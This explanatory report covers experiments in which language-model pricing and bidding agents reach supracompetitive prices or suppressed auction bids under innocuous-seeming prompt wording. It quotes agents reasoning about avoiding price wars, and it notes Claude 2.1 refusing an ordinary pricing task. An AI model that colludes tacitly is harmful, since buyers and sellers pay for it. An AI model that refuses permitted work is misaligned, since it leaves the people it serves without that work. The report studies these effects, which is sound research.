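# How Innocuous Wording in Instructions Steers Language Model Agents Toward Collusion

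## Pricing agents, competitive prices and collusion

Economists call it algorithmic collusion when pricing programs hold prices above the competitive level although nobody designed them to. Early studies looked at simple programs that learn by trial and error. Firms have since begun to hand pricing to language model agents, which take instructions in ordinary sentences, so collusion may also depend on how those instructions are worded. In experiments, such agents have kept prices high without being asked to collude, and researchers have changed those prices substantially by editing a few lines of the instructions.

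Pricing software is common, and a growing number of firms in travel, entertainment, retail and online platforms have adopted it over the past decade, according to the OECD background note *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025). Firms began using language models for pricing more recently. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) list Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for second-hand goods, among the businesses that have adopted pricing tools built on generative AI.

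### From instructions to a price

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Its developer trains it to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing, then trains it further so that people find its answers satisfactory. A language model agent is a program that repeatedly gives such a model a situation and carries out the action the model outputs. For a pricing agent, that action is setting a price. The firm that uses the agent, called its deployer, chooses the prompt, which states the task and the goal in ordinary language.

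Fish and colleagues needed only a simple setup. Each run lasts 300 rounds, and in every round each firm's agent sends the model one long prompt. The prompt opens with instructions to "set prices which maximize the user's profit in the long run". It then gives the cost of making one unit and a remark meant to discourage prices above a ceiling, which is a little over twice what a monopolist would charge. Next, it lists both firms' prices and the agent's own sales and profit for the last 100 rounds.

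In each round, the model explains its reasoning, writes down its "plans and insights" and chooses a price. The agent posts the price and, because the model keeps no memory between rounds, copies the notes into the prompt for the next round. If the model wrote in round 40 that the product sold well at 1.80, the prompt for round 41 includes that remark, and the model can keep, revise or drop it.

The instructions omit the demand formula, so the model has to infer from the record how buyers respond. They also omit whether a person or a program sets the rival's price. The two agents can communicate only through their prices, and the instructions do not recommend retaliating against a low-priced rival or avoiding a price war. Researchers in this field call such instructions "innocuous" because a merchant with no thought of collusion could have written them.

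### The market and its two benchmark prices

Fish and colleagues took their market from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, who had used it to study an earlier kind of pricing program. Two firms sell similar but not identical products. Each unit costs 1 to make, and both firms set their prices at the same moment. Demand follows the logit model, a standard formula for how buyers divide themselves among competing options:

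$$q_i = 100\cdot\frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}+e^{(2-p_2)/0.25}+1}, \qquad \pi_i = (p_i-1)\,q_i$$

Here *p* is a price, *q* the number of units sold and *π* the profit. The 2 is the quality of each product. The 0.25 measures differentiation, or how different the products seem to buyers; if it were smaller, buyers would respond more strongly to price differences. The 1 at the end of the denominator represents the outside option of buying neither product, which has a quality of 0. The 100 sets the scale, so that the language model reads "80.4 units sold" rather than "0.804". Because a language model might react to the size of the currency unit, Fish and colleagues multiplied all money amounts by 1, 3.2 or 10 in different runs, then divided the results by the same factor.

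In the simplest textbook model of price competition, named after Joseph Bertrand, firms sell identical products, the cheaper firm wins every buyer, and the price falls to cost. When products differ, each firm has some market power, so even fully competitive prices stay above cost, as *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) explains. The experiments therefore need a calculated benchmark for the competitive price, which *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) derives step by step.

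Let *s* be a firm's share of the 100 possible sales. If the firm raises its price slightly, it earns a little more on each of the *q* units it still sells. It also loses sales, at a rate of *q*(1 − *s*)/0.25, and each lost sale would have brought in a margin of *p* − 1. At the best price the gain and the loss balance, which gives

$$p = 1 + \frac{0.25}{1-s}$$

Both firms face the same condition, which is met when both charge about 1.473. Each firm then sells 47.1 units and earns 22.29 per round. This is the competitive, or Bertrand–Nash, price, at which neither firm can earn more in a single round by changing only its own price.

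A single owner of both firms would do the sum differently. When the owner raises the two prices together, a buyer who might have moved from one product to the other has no reason to move, and only those who give up on both products count as lost. The condition becomes

$$p = 1 + \frac{0.25}{1-2s}$$

and its solution, the monopoly price, is about 1.925. Each product now sells 36.5 units and earns 33.75. The gain comes from the buyers. Those who still buy pay about 31 percent more than at the competitive price, and 27 of the 100 possible sales do not take place at all, against 6 under competition. Any price above 1.473 is supracompetitive.

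### Why firms undercut, and what can stop them

Suppose both firms charge 1.925 and one considers cutting its price. If its rival still charges 1.925, its best price is about 1.66 by Garra's condition.

| | Prices | Units sold | Profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the competitive price | 1.473 and 1.473 | 47.1 and 47.1 | 22.29 and 22.29 |
| Both at the monopoly price | 1.925 and 1.925 | 36.5 and 36.5 | 33.75 and 33.75 |
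| One firm undercuts | 1.66 and 1.925 | 62.4 and 21.6 | 41.2 and 20.0 |

The cut raises the firm's profit for that round from 33.75 to about 41.2 and leaves the rival with about 20, less than it would earn under open competition. The rival has the same incentive to cut its price. If the firms took turns choosing the price that maximized their own profit for one round, prices would fall from 1.66 to 1.55, then 1.51, then 1.49, and settle at 1.473. Firms that set prices only once would therefore be unable to sustain the monopoly price.

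A market that opens every day is different, because a firm that cuts today meets its rival again tomorrow. Say the rival answers a cut by going down to the competitive price, and both firms stay there. The cut brought in about 7.4 extra, once. Every round afterwards costs the firm 33.75 − 22.29, or about 11.5. Whether the cut still pays depends on patience, which economists express as a discount factor *δ*: the value today of one unit of profit that arrives a round later. Staying at the monopoly price is the better choice if

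$$\frac{33.75}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 41.2 + \frac{\delta \cdot 22.29}{1-\delta}$$

which holds for any *δ* above roughly 0.4, the threshold that Calvano and colleagues also give. A firm that sets prices daily or hourly would normally be far more patient than that. The punishment need not last forever, either. A single round at the competitive price is enough to deter a firm whose discount factor exceeds about 0.65.

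The argument holds only if there is no known last round. If both firms knew which round was the last, both would cut their prices in it, because neither could be punished afterwards. Since they would cut prices in the last round anyway, the threat of doing so couldn't deter a cut in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Calvano and colleagues showed that programs can learn such punishments on their own. Their programs used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table estimating the profit from each price in each situation and updates it with experience. Once two programs had settled on high prices, the researchers forced one of them to cut its price for one round. The other responded with its own cut, for instance by about 13 percent, from a shared price of 1.78 to roughly 1.54. In most cases, both returned to their old prices after five to seven rounds.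 The program forced to cut its price ended up worse off in more than 95 percent of cases. The researchers also tested programs that gave little weight to future profit, which should make threats of punishment ineffective. With a discount factor of 0.35, the extra profit fell from over 80 percent of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit to 16 percent.

Many other prices are stable for the same reason as 1.925. At a common price of 1.60, each firm earns about 27.2 per round, and the best possible cut yields about 27.8, so even a very impatient firm, with a discount factor of 0.1, would keep its price at 1.60. The general result, known in game theory as the folk theorem, is that a wide range of outcomes can be stable when players are patient enough, as Bichler and colleagues note. The theorem does not determine which one occurs. Two pairs of equally patient firms in identical markets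 may end up at 1.50 and 1.90, with no firm in either pair having a reason to change its price. Because so many prices are stable, influences that look too slight to matter, such as the phrasing of a goal, can affect which one the firms reach.

### What counts as collusion

Collusion is explicit when firms communicate to agree on prices, bids or market shares, like the two merchants in Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* who fix a price over drinks in a tavern. It is tacit when competitors coordinate without communicating because they recognise what the OECD calls "their mutual interdependence". Each keeps its price up because it expects the others to react if it does not. Competition law mostly concerns agreements, so tacit collusion is largely outside its reach. The agents in the market described above cannot exchange messages, so any collusion between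 them would be tacit.

Researchers disagree about how much evidence is needed to call an outcome collusion. Fish and colleagues take a broad definition of algorithmic collusion from Abada, Harrington, Lambin and Meylahn: learning algorithms produce supracompetitive outcomes that no human designed them to produce. This definition depends only on prices and human intent. It would exclude a case in which a deployer told an agent to keep prices high in step with the rival, because the deployer designed that outcome.

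Calvano and colleagues count high prices as collusion only when a scheme of reward and punishment makes them worth keeping. They argue that high prices alone are not enough evidence, because a program may have failed to learn how to maximize its profit. They point to a 2008 experiment in which Waltman and Kaymak let Q-learning programs choose how much to produce. The programs held back output, which raised prices, and they did so even more when they had no memory of past rounds. A program without memory cannot punish anyone, so those high prices look more like a mistake than collusion.

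A more recent result shows why the difference between these definitions matters. As Quanta Magazine reports, Natalie Collina, Eshwar Arunachaleswaran and three colleagues studied a seller that draws its price at random from a fixed set of probabilities and ignores its competitor, so it cannot threaten anyone. Prices still end up high when the competitor uses a common, well-behaved type of learning algorithm, and neither side gains by switching to another method. Although buyers pay those high prices, the computer scientist Jason Hartline declines to call this collusion because "collusion is a two-way thing".

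In experiments with language models, an average price above 1.473 therefore establishes algorithmic collusion only in the broad sense. To establish tacit collusion in the strict sense, a researcher has to show how an agent responds when its rival cuts its price, or that the expectation of such a response keeps the agent's own price up.

### The collusion index

Raw prices are hard to compare across markets, so researchers convert them into a score that is 0 at the competitive level and 1 at the monopoly level. Garra computes this collusion index from the average price $\bar p$, Calvano and colleagues from the average profit per firm $\bar\pi$:

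$$\Delta_{\text{price}} = \frac{\bar p - 1.473}{1.925 - 1.473}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{profit}} = \frac{\bar\pi - 22.29}{33.75 - 22.29}$$

Garra measured an average price of 1.730 in one group of runs. This is 0.257 above the competitive price, out of a possible 0.452, so the index is 0.257/0.452 = 0.569.

The two versions can differ considerably. If both firms charged exactly 1.730, each would earn about 31.2 per round, and the profit version would be 0.78. Profit rises steeply just above the competitive price and hardly at all near the monopoly price, so firms collect most of the gain well before they reach the monopoly price. Above that price, the price version keeps rising while the profit version falls. At a common price of 2.10, the price version is 1.39, but the profit version is back down to 0.80 because the firms have lost sales. A high score on the price version can therefore mean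 harm to buyers without much benefit to the sellers.

### Why the earlier programs caused limited alarm

In experiments by Calvano and colleagues, Q-learning programs that started with no knowledge of the market earned profits 70 to 90 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, without communicating or being instructed to collude. But they typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. If they set one price an hour, a million rounds would take more than a century.

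Learning is slow because the program corrects only one cell of its table per round. With 15 possible prices per firm, the table has 3,375 cells, and the program has to try prices at random to fill them all. While one program experiments, the other cannot learn a stable response to it. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) used a faster algorithm, which treats neighbouring prices as related and so learns about many of them at once. It could reach collusive prices within about 50,000 rounds, or nearly six years of hourly pricing, and in 36 percent of simulations it learned punishments that made a one-round price cut unprofitable. Few firms would let a program experiment with live prices for that long, and the OECD lists the losses they might bear in the meantime as one reason this kind of collusion may be unlikely in practice.

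A language model doesn't need this training in the market. Its developer has already trained it on general text, so it can start setting prices in an unfamiliar market on the first day. A complete run by Fish and colleagues takes 300 rounds, or twelve and a half days at one price an hour.

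## Two instructions that differ in a few lines

Fish and colleagues measured how the wording of the opening paragraph of a pricing agent's prompt, which a manager writes, affects the agent's prices. They kept the market, the model and the stated goal fixed and changed only the last lines of the paragraph.

### What makes wording innocuous

Wording is innocuous if it meets three conditions. First, it doesn't mention coordination with a rival, retaliation or a target price. Second, an ordinary manager would see nothing wrong with it. Third, nobody can tell from its meaning how it will affect prices, so finding out requires running the agent.

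The last condition is the troublesome one, because if harmful instructions always looked harmful, a firm or a regulator could find them by reading. There is some evidence that reading is not enough. In *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, Neves and Bussmann (2026) simulated a two-firm market with language model agents in English and in Portuguese, and the language influenced the outcomes. A translation is supposed to preserve meaning, so the agents were probably responding to something in the text other than its meaning.

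Four phrases show where the definition draws the line.

The phrase "in the long run" is innocuous, since nearly every manager wants lasting profit. To an economist it might suggest patience, which can sustain high prices but also many lower ones. A seller might also pursue long-run profit by charging little now to win customers. When Fish and colleagues replaced the phrase with a stated preference for early profit, which in theory should weaken collusion, prices barely changed.

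"Do not undermine profitability" is also innocuous wording. Read literally, it adds nothing to an instruction to maximize profit, and it applies equally to prices that are too high and too low. If a rival charges the competitive price of 1.473, a firm earns 22.29 per round by charging the same, about 4 by charging 1.05, and less than 2 by charging 2.60, so both the lower and the higher price undermine its profitability.

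"Avoid price wars" is not innocuous, although many managers would write it without hesitation. In a price war, firms answer each other's price cuts with their own, so the phrase introduces the idea of retaliation. Its effect is also easy to predict, because an agent told to avoid a price war has a reason not to cut its price. Prices rose when Fish and colleagues added sentences of this kind to agents' notes.

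"Only the most profitable agent survives" is a harder case. It contains nothing about coordination, and if anything it stresses rivalry. Suppose each agent took it literally and cared only about the gap between its own profit and its rival's. Raising the price would then carry an extra cost, because some of the buyers who leave go to the rival and add to the rival's profit. With *s* again standing for a firm's share of the 100 possible sales, the gain from a slightly higher price balances the two costs when

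$$q = \frac{(p-1)\,q\,(1-s)}{0.25} + \frac{(p-1)\,q\,s}{0.25}$$

The shares cancel, which leaves *p* = 1.25. Two agents with this goal would charge far less than the competitive price. But a model trained on human writing could just as well take the phrase as a threat and become cautious about its margins, which would push prices up. The phrase is innocuous because its wording doesn't determine which of these happens.

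### The shared text and the two additions

Both wordings in the main experiment begin with the same three sentences, which Fish and colleagues label P0. The agent reads that its task is to help a user set a suitable price, and that it will receive past prices and profits along with files written by "a previous copy of yourself". The third sentence makes long-run profit the agent's "TOP PRIORITY".

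The profit wording, P1, adds one 28-word sentence to P0, and the undercutting wording, P2, adds two sentences totaling 53 words. Both additions begin with the same ten words, a request that the agent explore many pricing strategies.

| | Profit wording (P1) | Undercutting wording (P2) |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of exploration | No further detail | "including possibly risky or aggressive options" |
| What to keep in mind | The primary goal of maximizing profit | "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold" |
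| Limit on the agent | "you should not take actions which undermine profitability" | Settle on a strategy only once confident that it is the most profitable |

A manager could approve either text, because neither addition mentions matching a rival's price or punishing a rival. P2 refers to a competitor only to state a fact that any shopkeeper knows.

P1 and P2 differ in every row of the table, so a gap in prices between them shows that wording matters but not which phrase is responsible. The two-firm experiment also has no runs with P0 alone, so it cannot show whether P1 raises prices above what the bare goal would produce, P2 lowers them, or both.

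### Choosing a model and isolating the agents

Before putting two agents in a market, Fish and colleagues checked which models could set prices at all. They gave each of five models the P0 text and had it set prices for a single seller in three runs of 300 rounds. Only GPT-4 settled at the monopoly price, and it did so in all three runs. From round 101 onwards, it captured 99 percent of the possible profit in 96 percent of rounds.

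The other models failed in different ways. GPT-3.5 and Claude Instant gave usable answers but never settled at the right price. Llama 2 Chat 13B could not follow the required answer format. Claude 2.1 ended two of its three runs by refusing the task, and in one refusal it wrote that pricing advice might "take advantage of consumers".

This preliminary test partly answers a concern of Calvano and colleagues, who warned that a program may set high prices because it has not learned to maximize its profit. GPT-4 could find the most profitable price when it had no rival, so if it charged more than the competitive price against a rival, general incompetence at pricing would be a poor explanation.

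The agents' notes also mattered. In another test, with a single seller, GPT-4 reached the monopoly price in all 12 runs when it could keep its notes, but in only 6 when the researchers erased both note files after every round. Agents without notes could still see 100 rounds of prices and sales, so this record alone was often not enough for them to find the monopoly price.

A sample prompt that Fish and colleagues print gives an idea of what an agent works with. It comes from a trial with another, similar wording, and shows the tenth round. In the first round, the agent had charged 1.50 while its rival charged 3.75, and it sold 88 units. Over the next rounds the prices moved closer together:

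| Round | Agent's price | Rival's price | Agent's sales | Agent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.75 | 2.50 | 70.5 | 52.9 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2.25 | 74.8 | 48.6 |
| 6 | 2.15 | 2.00 | 21.5 | 24.8 |
| 7 | 1.95 | 1.90 | 32.9 | 31.3 |
| 8 | 1.85 | 1.85 | 39.2 | 33.4 |
| 9 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 40.8 | 32.7 |

In its notes from these rounds, the agent recorded that pricing slightly below the competitor had earned the most, and it planned to stay 0.25 to 0.50 below. By round 8, both firms were earning almost the full monopoly profit of 33.75, although neither had any information about the monopoly price. The competitor's price had come down from far above that level, and in a market that starts this way, the outcome depends on where prices stop falling.

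The researchers also ruled out a less obvious way for the agents to communicate. If OpenAI had trained later versions of GPT-4 on the agents' prompts, information could have passed between agents through the model. OpenAI excluded these prompts from training, so the agents could communicate only through the prices they posted.

Fish and colleagues then ran the two-firm market 21 times with each wording, in December 2023 and January 2024. Each set of 21 included seven runs at each of the three currency scales, and both firms in a run received the same wording. The model's answers are partly random, so even runs with identical starting conditions took different courses. For each run, the researchers averaged prices and profits over the last 50 of 300 rounds.

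### Prices and profits on GPT-4

Both wordings produced prices and profits above competitive levels. Even under P2, which includes the reminder about undercutting, the average price was 1.689, about 15 percent above the competitive price, and the average profit per firm was 28.6. The collusion index was 0.48 based on prices and 0.55 based on profits, roughly halfway from competition to monopoly.

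P1 led to much higher prices still, in some cases above the monopoly price of 1.925. Total profits came close to 67.5 per round, the most the two firms could earn together. Fish and colleagues compared the two groups with a Welch's t-test, using one firm from each run because two firms that react to each other are not independent observations. If the wording made no difference, the probability of a price gap at least this large arising by chance would be below 0.00001.

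The statistical evidence on total profit is weaker, with a p-value below 0.05, probably in part because profit changes little around the monopoly price. If both firms charged 1.689, each would earn about 30.1. If both charged 2.05, which is above the monopoly price, each would earn about 32.6. Profit would be only 8 percent higher, while the price would be 21 percent higher.

The overshooting is also hard to reconcile with the text of P1, which includes the sentence "you should not take actions which undermine profitability." An agent that charges more than the monopoly price earns less than it could, so agents that followed this sentence literally would not have kept their prices that high.

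The overall direction of the result was arguably foreseeable. P2 contains a reminder that low prices sell more, and prices under P2 were lower. Fish and colleagues describe the result as in line with the "hints" in P2. P2 therefore only partly meets the third condition for innocuous wording. But few readers would have guessed that prices under P2 would still end up halfway to monopoly, or that a routine reminder about profitability would go with near-monopoly profits.

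Garra repeated the comparison on a different model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and found the same ordering, though at lower prices. Fish and colleagues ran P1 on the newer GPT-5.2, and it again led to supracompetitive prices.

### Did P2 simply give the agents more information?

P2 includes a fact about demand that P1 lacks, so P1 agents may have charged more because they didn't know that a lower price would attract buyers. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found in 2023 that Q-learning programs behave quite differently once they are given the information that demand falls as the price rises. If the same were true of language models, the difference in prices would be due mainly to missing information rather than wording.

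To test this, Fish and colleagues set up new agents with each wording but no market history or notes. They asked for a yes-or-no answer instead of a price. The question was whether pricing below a competitor typically leads to more product sold, and they asked it 20 times per wording. Both P1 and P2 agents answered yes every time.

The result rules out plain ignorance, but it is weaker evidence of what the agents consider when they set a price, because the question itself reminds them of the relevant fact. A person can know that exercise lowers blood pressure and still not think of it when choosing between the stairs and the lift. At least some P1 agents did think of undercutting without being asked about it, since one of the plans they wrote during the experiment included the idea to "test marginal undercutting of competitor's pricing in the next few rounds".

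The agents also had the market record. In the sample prompt above, the agent sold 74.8 units when it charged 0.60 less than its rival and 21.5 units in the next round, when it charged 0.15 more. Even an agent that started out knowing nothing about demand would have had hundreds of rounds to learn.

P2 therefore more likely changes how much weight an agent gives to a fact it already has. Garra describes this as a change in the "strategic frame" through which agents interpret the market. Another explanation is possible, because P2 also invites risky experiments and discourages the agent from settling early, and P1 does neither. An agent that keeps trying low prices to gather information would lower the average price without thinking any differently about its rival. The yes-or-no test does not address this explanation.

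### Random demand and unequal products

In the main runs, the same pair of prices always led to the same sales. Real markets are less regular, so Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with fluctuating demand. In every round, they drew the quality of the outside option at random from −0.05, 0 and 0.05. They also added a sentence to both wordings, warning that "the same price might earn different profits on different days".

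These fluctuations are small. When both firms charge the competitive price, each sells between 46.5 and 47.6 units, depending on the draw. At the monopoly price the range is wider, from 34.4 to 38.4. Unstable demand threatens collusion most when a firm cannot tell whether it lost sales to a weak market or to a rival's secret discount. Here the agents could rule out a secret discount because they still saw each other's exact prices. The check shows that the result does not depend on perfectly regular feedback, but it does not cover markets in which firms must guess their rivals' prices.

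A second check raised one firm's product quality to 2.75 and kept the other's at 2. At equal prices, the better product would outsell the other by about 20 to 1. The condition for the best price gives competitive prices of roughly 1.34 for the weaker firm and 1.86 for the stronger one. At those prices, the stronger firm would make about 71 of the 100 possible sales. Under both wordings, both firms charged more than these competitive prices and earned more than competitive profits. The stronger firm set the higher price and made the higher profit.

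An earlier version of the paper includes a third check, in which the rival was one of the Q-learning programs that Calvano and colleagues studied. Within 300 rounds such a program has barely begun to learn, so its prices are close to random. P1 agents still charged more than P2 agents. The rival was neither rewarding high prices nor punishing low ones, so the wording must affect an agent's pricing even when no rival cooperates. The agent might still have expected a reaction, since it could not know what kind of rival it faced.

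P1 led to higher prices than P2 in each of these settings, but the strength of the evidence varies a good deal:

| Setting | Runs per wording | Probability of so large a price gap by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 21 | below 0.00001 |
| Random demand | 21 | below 0.001 |
| Q-learning rival | 12 | below 0.05 |
| Unequal products | 12 | below 0.10 |

The last result misses the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Fish and colleagues call it only marginally significant and point to the smaller number of runs. Wording might also matter less when firms are very different, but 12 runs are too few to tell. This does not weaken the finding that prices were supracompetitive with unequal products, because that finding holds for each wording separately.

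### The same test in an auction

Fish and colleagues also ran a first-price auction experiment, and its two texts are much closer than P1 and P2. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Two agents bid for the same kind of item in every round, and both value it equally. If they tie, the winner is chosen at random. After each round, the winner learns the lowest bid that would have won, and the loser learns the winning bid. Google introduced this kind of feedback when it switched its advertising auctions to the first-price format.

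In a single round, competition leaves the bidders with little or no profit. If both bid 0.80 for an item worth 1.00, each wins half the time and earns 0.10 on average. Either could bid 0.81 instead, win every time and earn 0.19. The same incentive exists at nearly every higher bid, so bids rise until they reach the full value or stop a cent short of it. Bidders collude here by keeping bids low, which reduces the seller's revenue. Banchio and Skrzypacz had already shown in 2022 that Q-learning programs can end up colluding in this auction.

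Both texts start with P0, adapted to bidding. Both then encourage exploration, allow risky or aggressive options, and include the warning against settling on a strategy too early. They differ only in one clause, which in the first text is a reminder that a winner who bids less pays less and so earns more, and in the second is a reminder that a higher bid is more likely to win. Both statements are true in every first-price auction. In a talk in April 2025, Fish and colleagues summed up the difference as "which fact to emphasize".

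A sample prompt with the first text shows how such a run can begin. The item was worth 1.00 to the agent, which bid 0.90 in the first round, won, and learned that 0.30 would have been enough. It noted that competition was low and that it could try much lower bids. In the second round it bid 0.40 and lost to a bid of 0.50.

Fish and colleagues ran the auction 12 times with each text, again on GPT-4:

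| Fact stressed in the text | Typical bids | Average profit per bidder, as a share of the item's value |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bids mean lower payments | Often well below the item's value | 0.115 |
| Higher bids win more often | Close to the item's full value | 0.006 |

The probability of a difference in profits this large arising by chance is below 0.01. The bidders' extra profit comes from the seller's revenue. When the two bidders earn 0.115 each, the seller receives about 77 cents per dollar of the item's value, compared with almost 99 cents under the other text.

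The auction avoids the pricing experiment's doubt about exploration, because both texts contain the same invitation to take risks and the same warning about settling early. Only the fact each text stresses can explain the gap. The direction is again easy to guess, since a reminder about low payments would plausibly lower bids. The low bids are still remarkable, because each agent had an obvious way to earn more. If both bid 0.77 and each won half the time, each would earn 0.115 per round on average. An agent that bid 0.78 instead would win every round and earn 0.22, nearly twice as much, until its rival responded.

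## Instructions about the long run

P1 and P2 share the sentence that makes long-run profit the agent's top priority, so comparing them can't isolate that sentence's effect. An economist would probably look at this sentence first, because although "long-term profit" is ordinary business language, a firm's concern for later profit is what makes high prices stable in theory. Two groups of researchers have changed what pricing agents read about time. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, brought prices down from 22 percent above the competitive level to almost exactly that level. Fish and colleagues tried another wording, and prices hardly changed.

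### How much patience a high price needs

The monopoly price is stable for any discount factor *δ* above roughly 0.4 if a rival would answer a cut by charging the competitive price forever. The same condition applies to any shared price. With $\pi^c$ for the profit from keeping that price, $\pi^d$ for the profit from the best one-round cut and $\pi^*$ for the competitive profit, it becomes, here with the figures for the monopoly price,

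$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{\pi^d-\pi^c}{\pi^d-\pi^*} \;=\; \frac{41.2-33.75}{41.2-22.29} \;\approx\; 0.39$$

Keppo and colleagues derive the same formula for a simplified market, in which a cheating firm can only drop to the competitive price. They prove that both firms have to meet the threshold, and that it rises with the price the firms are trying to hold. The market in these experiments follows the same pattern:

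| Shared price | Profit per firm | Profit from the best one-round cut | Lowest discount factor that keeps the price stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.60 | 27.2 | 27.8 | 0.10 |
| 1.70 | 30.4 | 32.1 | 0.17 |
| 1.80 | 32.7 | 36.4 | 0.26 |
| 1.925 | 33.75 | 41.2 | 0.39 |

All of these thresholds are very low by business standards. For a firm that sets prices daily and faces an interest rate of 10 percent a year, the discount factor is about 0.9997. Theory therefore makes a precise prediction only for an agent that cares little or nothing about the future. At a discount factor of 0, the competitive price of 1.473 is the only stable one, while at 0.95 every price from 1.473 to 1.925 is stable. An instruction to pursue long-run profit allows high prices but doesn't make them likely.

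### Patience as a number in the prompt

Keppo and colleagues ran their main experiments on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. As the only seller, the model found a price within 1 percent of the best price, so it could do the basic task. The researchers then put two agents in the market that Fish and colleagues had used, again without telling them the demand formula.

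The full prompt appears in *Essays on emerging technologies and sustainability*, the dissertation of co-author Li (2026). The prompt tells the agent to set prices that "maximize your own profit in the long run" and, below the unit cost, lists "Discount factor (delta) 0.95". Short-sighted agents had a discount factor of 0, and Keppo and colleagues describe them as instructed to maximize only immediate profit. The printed template shows only the version for patient agents, so short-sighted agents may have read "in the long run" alongside a discount factor of 0, or the researchers may have changed both lines.

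Each condition had ten runs. A run ended once the two prices had stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 rounds in a row, or after 1,000 rounds. The researchers later repeated the comparison with five runs per condition on GPT-5-mini, a commercial model from OpenAI.

| Pair of agents | DeepSeek-R1: average price | Compared with the competitive price | GPT-5-mini: average price | Compared with the competitive price |
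|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.801 | +22% | 2.312 | +57% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.619 | +10% | 1.999 | +36% |
| Both short-sighted | 1.472 | about 0% | 1.046 | −29% |

In the DeepSeek results, the standard deviation of the average price across runs was below 0.03 within each condition, while average prices in different conditions were at least 0.14 apart. Two patient agents charging 1.80 each earn about 97 percent of the monopoly profit. Their written explanations also refer to the instruction. One agent wrote in round 16 that "the discount factor of 0.95 stresses future gains", and another justified a price of 1.79 as a way to avoid a price war.

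The results match the theory at both extremes, but the experiment included no discount factors in between. In theory, 0.6 supports the monopoly price as well as 0.95 does, and 0.2 supports prices up to a little above 1.70. Without runs at values like these, it is hard to know whether the model weighs later profit against present profit or associates one number with cooperation and the other with competition. The second is plausible because the prompt describes "an oligopolistic market" and gives the discount factor its textbook symbol, and economics textbooks associate a high delta with collusion. A manager who writes "think long term" provides none of these cues.

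GPT-5-mini's results give another reason for doubt. Its prices moved in the same direction as DeepSeek's, and much further, but to levels that make little sense for either goal. If both patient agents charge 2.312, each earns about 23.9 per round, only 7 percent more than under competition. Each would earn 33.75 if both lowered their prices to 1.925. If both short-sighted agents charge 1.046, each earns about 2.3. Either could earn 7.9 in the same round by raising its price to 1.33, as an agent interested only in immediate profit should. The horizon wording seems to have given this model a general push towards high or low prices, and neither pair calculated well.

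### When only one firm is patient

In theory, a mixed pair should compete down to 1.473, because keeping prices higher requires patience from both firms. That did not happen with either model. In a DeepSeek run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient agent settled at about 1.65 and the short-sighted one at about 1.60. The short-sighted agent nearly followed its instruction, since its best immediate reply, 1.55, would have earned it only about 1 percent more. The patient agent could also have earned more in the short run by cutting its price, but it kept its price where it was and wrote of "avoiding price wars". Prices stayed above the competitive level mainly because the patient agent did not cut its price.

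This restraint helps the rival more than the patient firm itself, so a manager might expect to do better with a short-sighted agent. The demand formula from the first section allows a rough check. It gives these profits per round for a firm's own agent, at the prices the DeepSeek agents reached:

| | Rival's agent is patient | Rival's agent is short-sighted |
|---|---|---|
| Own agent is patient | 32.7 | 26.4 |
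| Own agent is short-sighted | 29.8 | 22.3 |

A firm earns more with the patient wording in both columns, so a manager who knew these figures would choose it whatever the rival did. The rival's manager would reason the same way, and both firms would end up with the pair of instructions that produces the highest prices, without any contact between them and without either manager wanting to collude. The two mixed entries rest on a single run, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but they suggest that firms would have no commercial reason to give up long-run wording on their own.

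### A preference for early profit

Fish and colleagues tested whether an instruction to discount the future would lower prices, as the economist Joseph Harrington had suggested. They started with a wording, P2, under which GPT-4 agents charged about 1.69. In a laboratory experiment published in 1993, Feinberg and Husted had found that discounting weakened collusion between human subjects.

The new text, P3, keeps most of P2, including the reminder that undercutting sells more, but replaces the sentence about long-run profit being the "TOP PRIORITY". The agent must still maximize its profit across many rounds, but it now also reads that "profit received sooner is always preferred to profit received later". Fish and colleagues ran the market 12 times with this text, for 300 rounds each.

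| Last 50 rounds | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average price | 1.689 | 1.685 |
| Median price | 1.663 | 1.680 |
| Average profit per firm | 28.6 | 28.3 |

The average price fell by less than half a cent, and the median rose by nearly two cents. Twelve runs could be too few to detect a modest effect, but these figures show no sign of one.

The agents' notes did change. A plan written under P3 was 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars as a plan written under P2, and 1.8 times as likely to express concern about them. Of the 94 sentences under P3 that contained the term "price war", 91 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Fish and colleagues speculate that an instruction to care less about the future made the model "think" about it more. They compare this to ironic process theory in psychology, which holds that people who try to suppress a thought often find it returning.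 On this account, discounting lowered prices while the extra worry about price wars raised them.

That may be right, but the two effects would have to cancel almost perfectly. A simpler explanation for the price is that P3 requires very little. Anyone with a discount factor below 1 prefers earlier profit to later profit. The patient agents of Keppo and colleagues, with a discount factor of 0.95, had that preference and still charged 1.80. A shared price of 1.689 would become unstable only if the discount factor fell below about 0.17, so that a dollar tomorrow was worth less than 17 cents today. Fish and colleagues write that a perfectly rational agent would be expected to collude less under such instructions. This holds if the discounting is heavy, but P3 doesn't specify how heavy it is, so a rational firm could follow the instructions fully without changing its price.

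The unchanged price is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 ignores instructions about time. The increase in price-war talk is harder to explain, because a mild preference for early profit gives an agent no new reason to discuss retaliation.

### Model, definiteness and attention to the future

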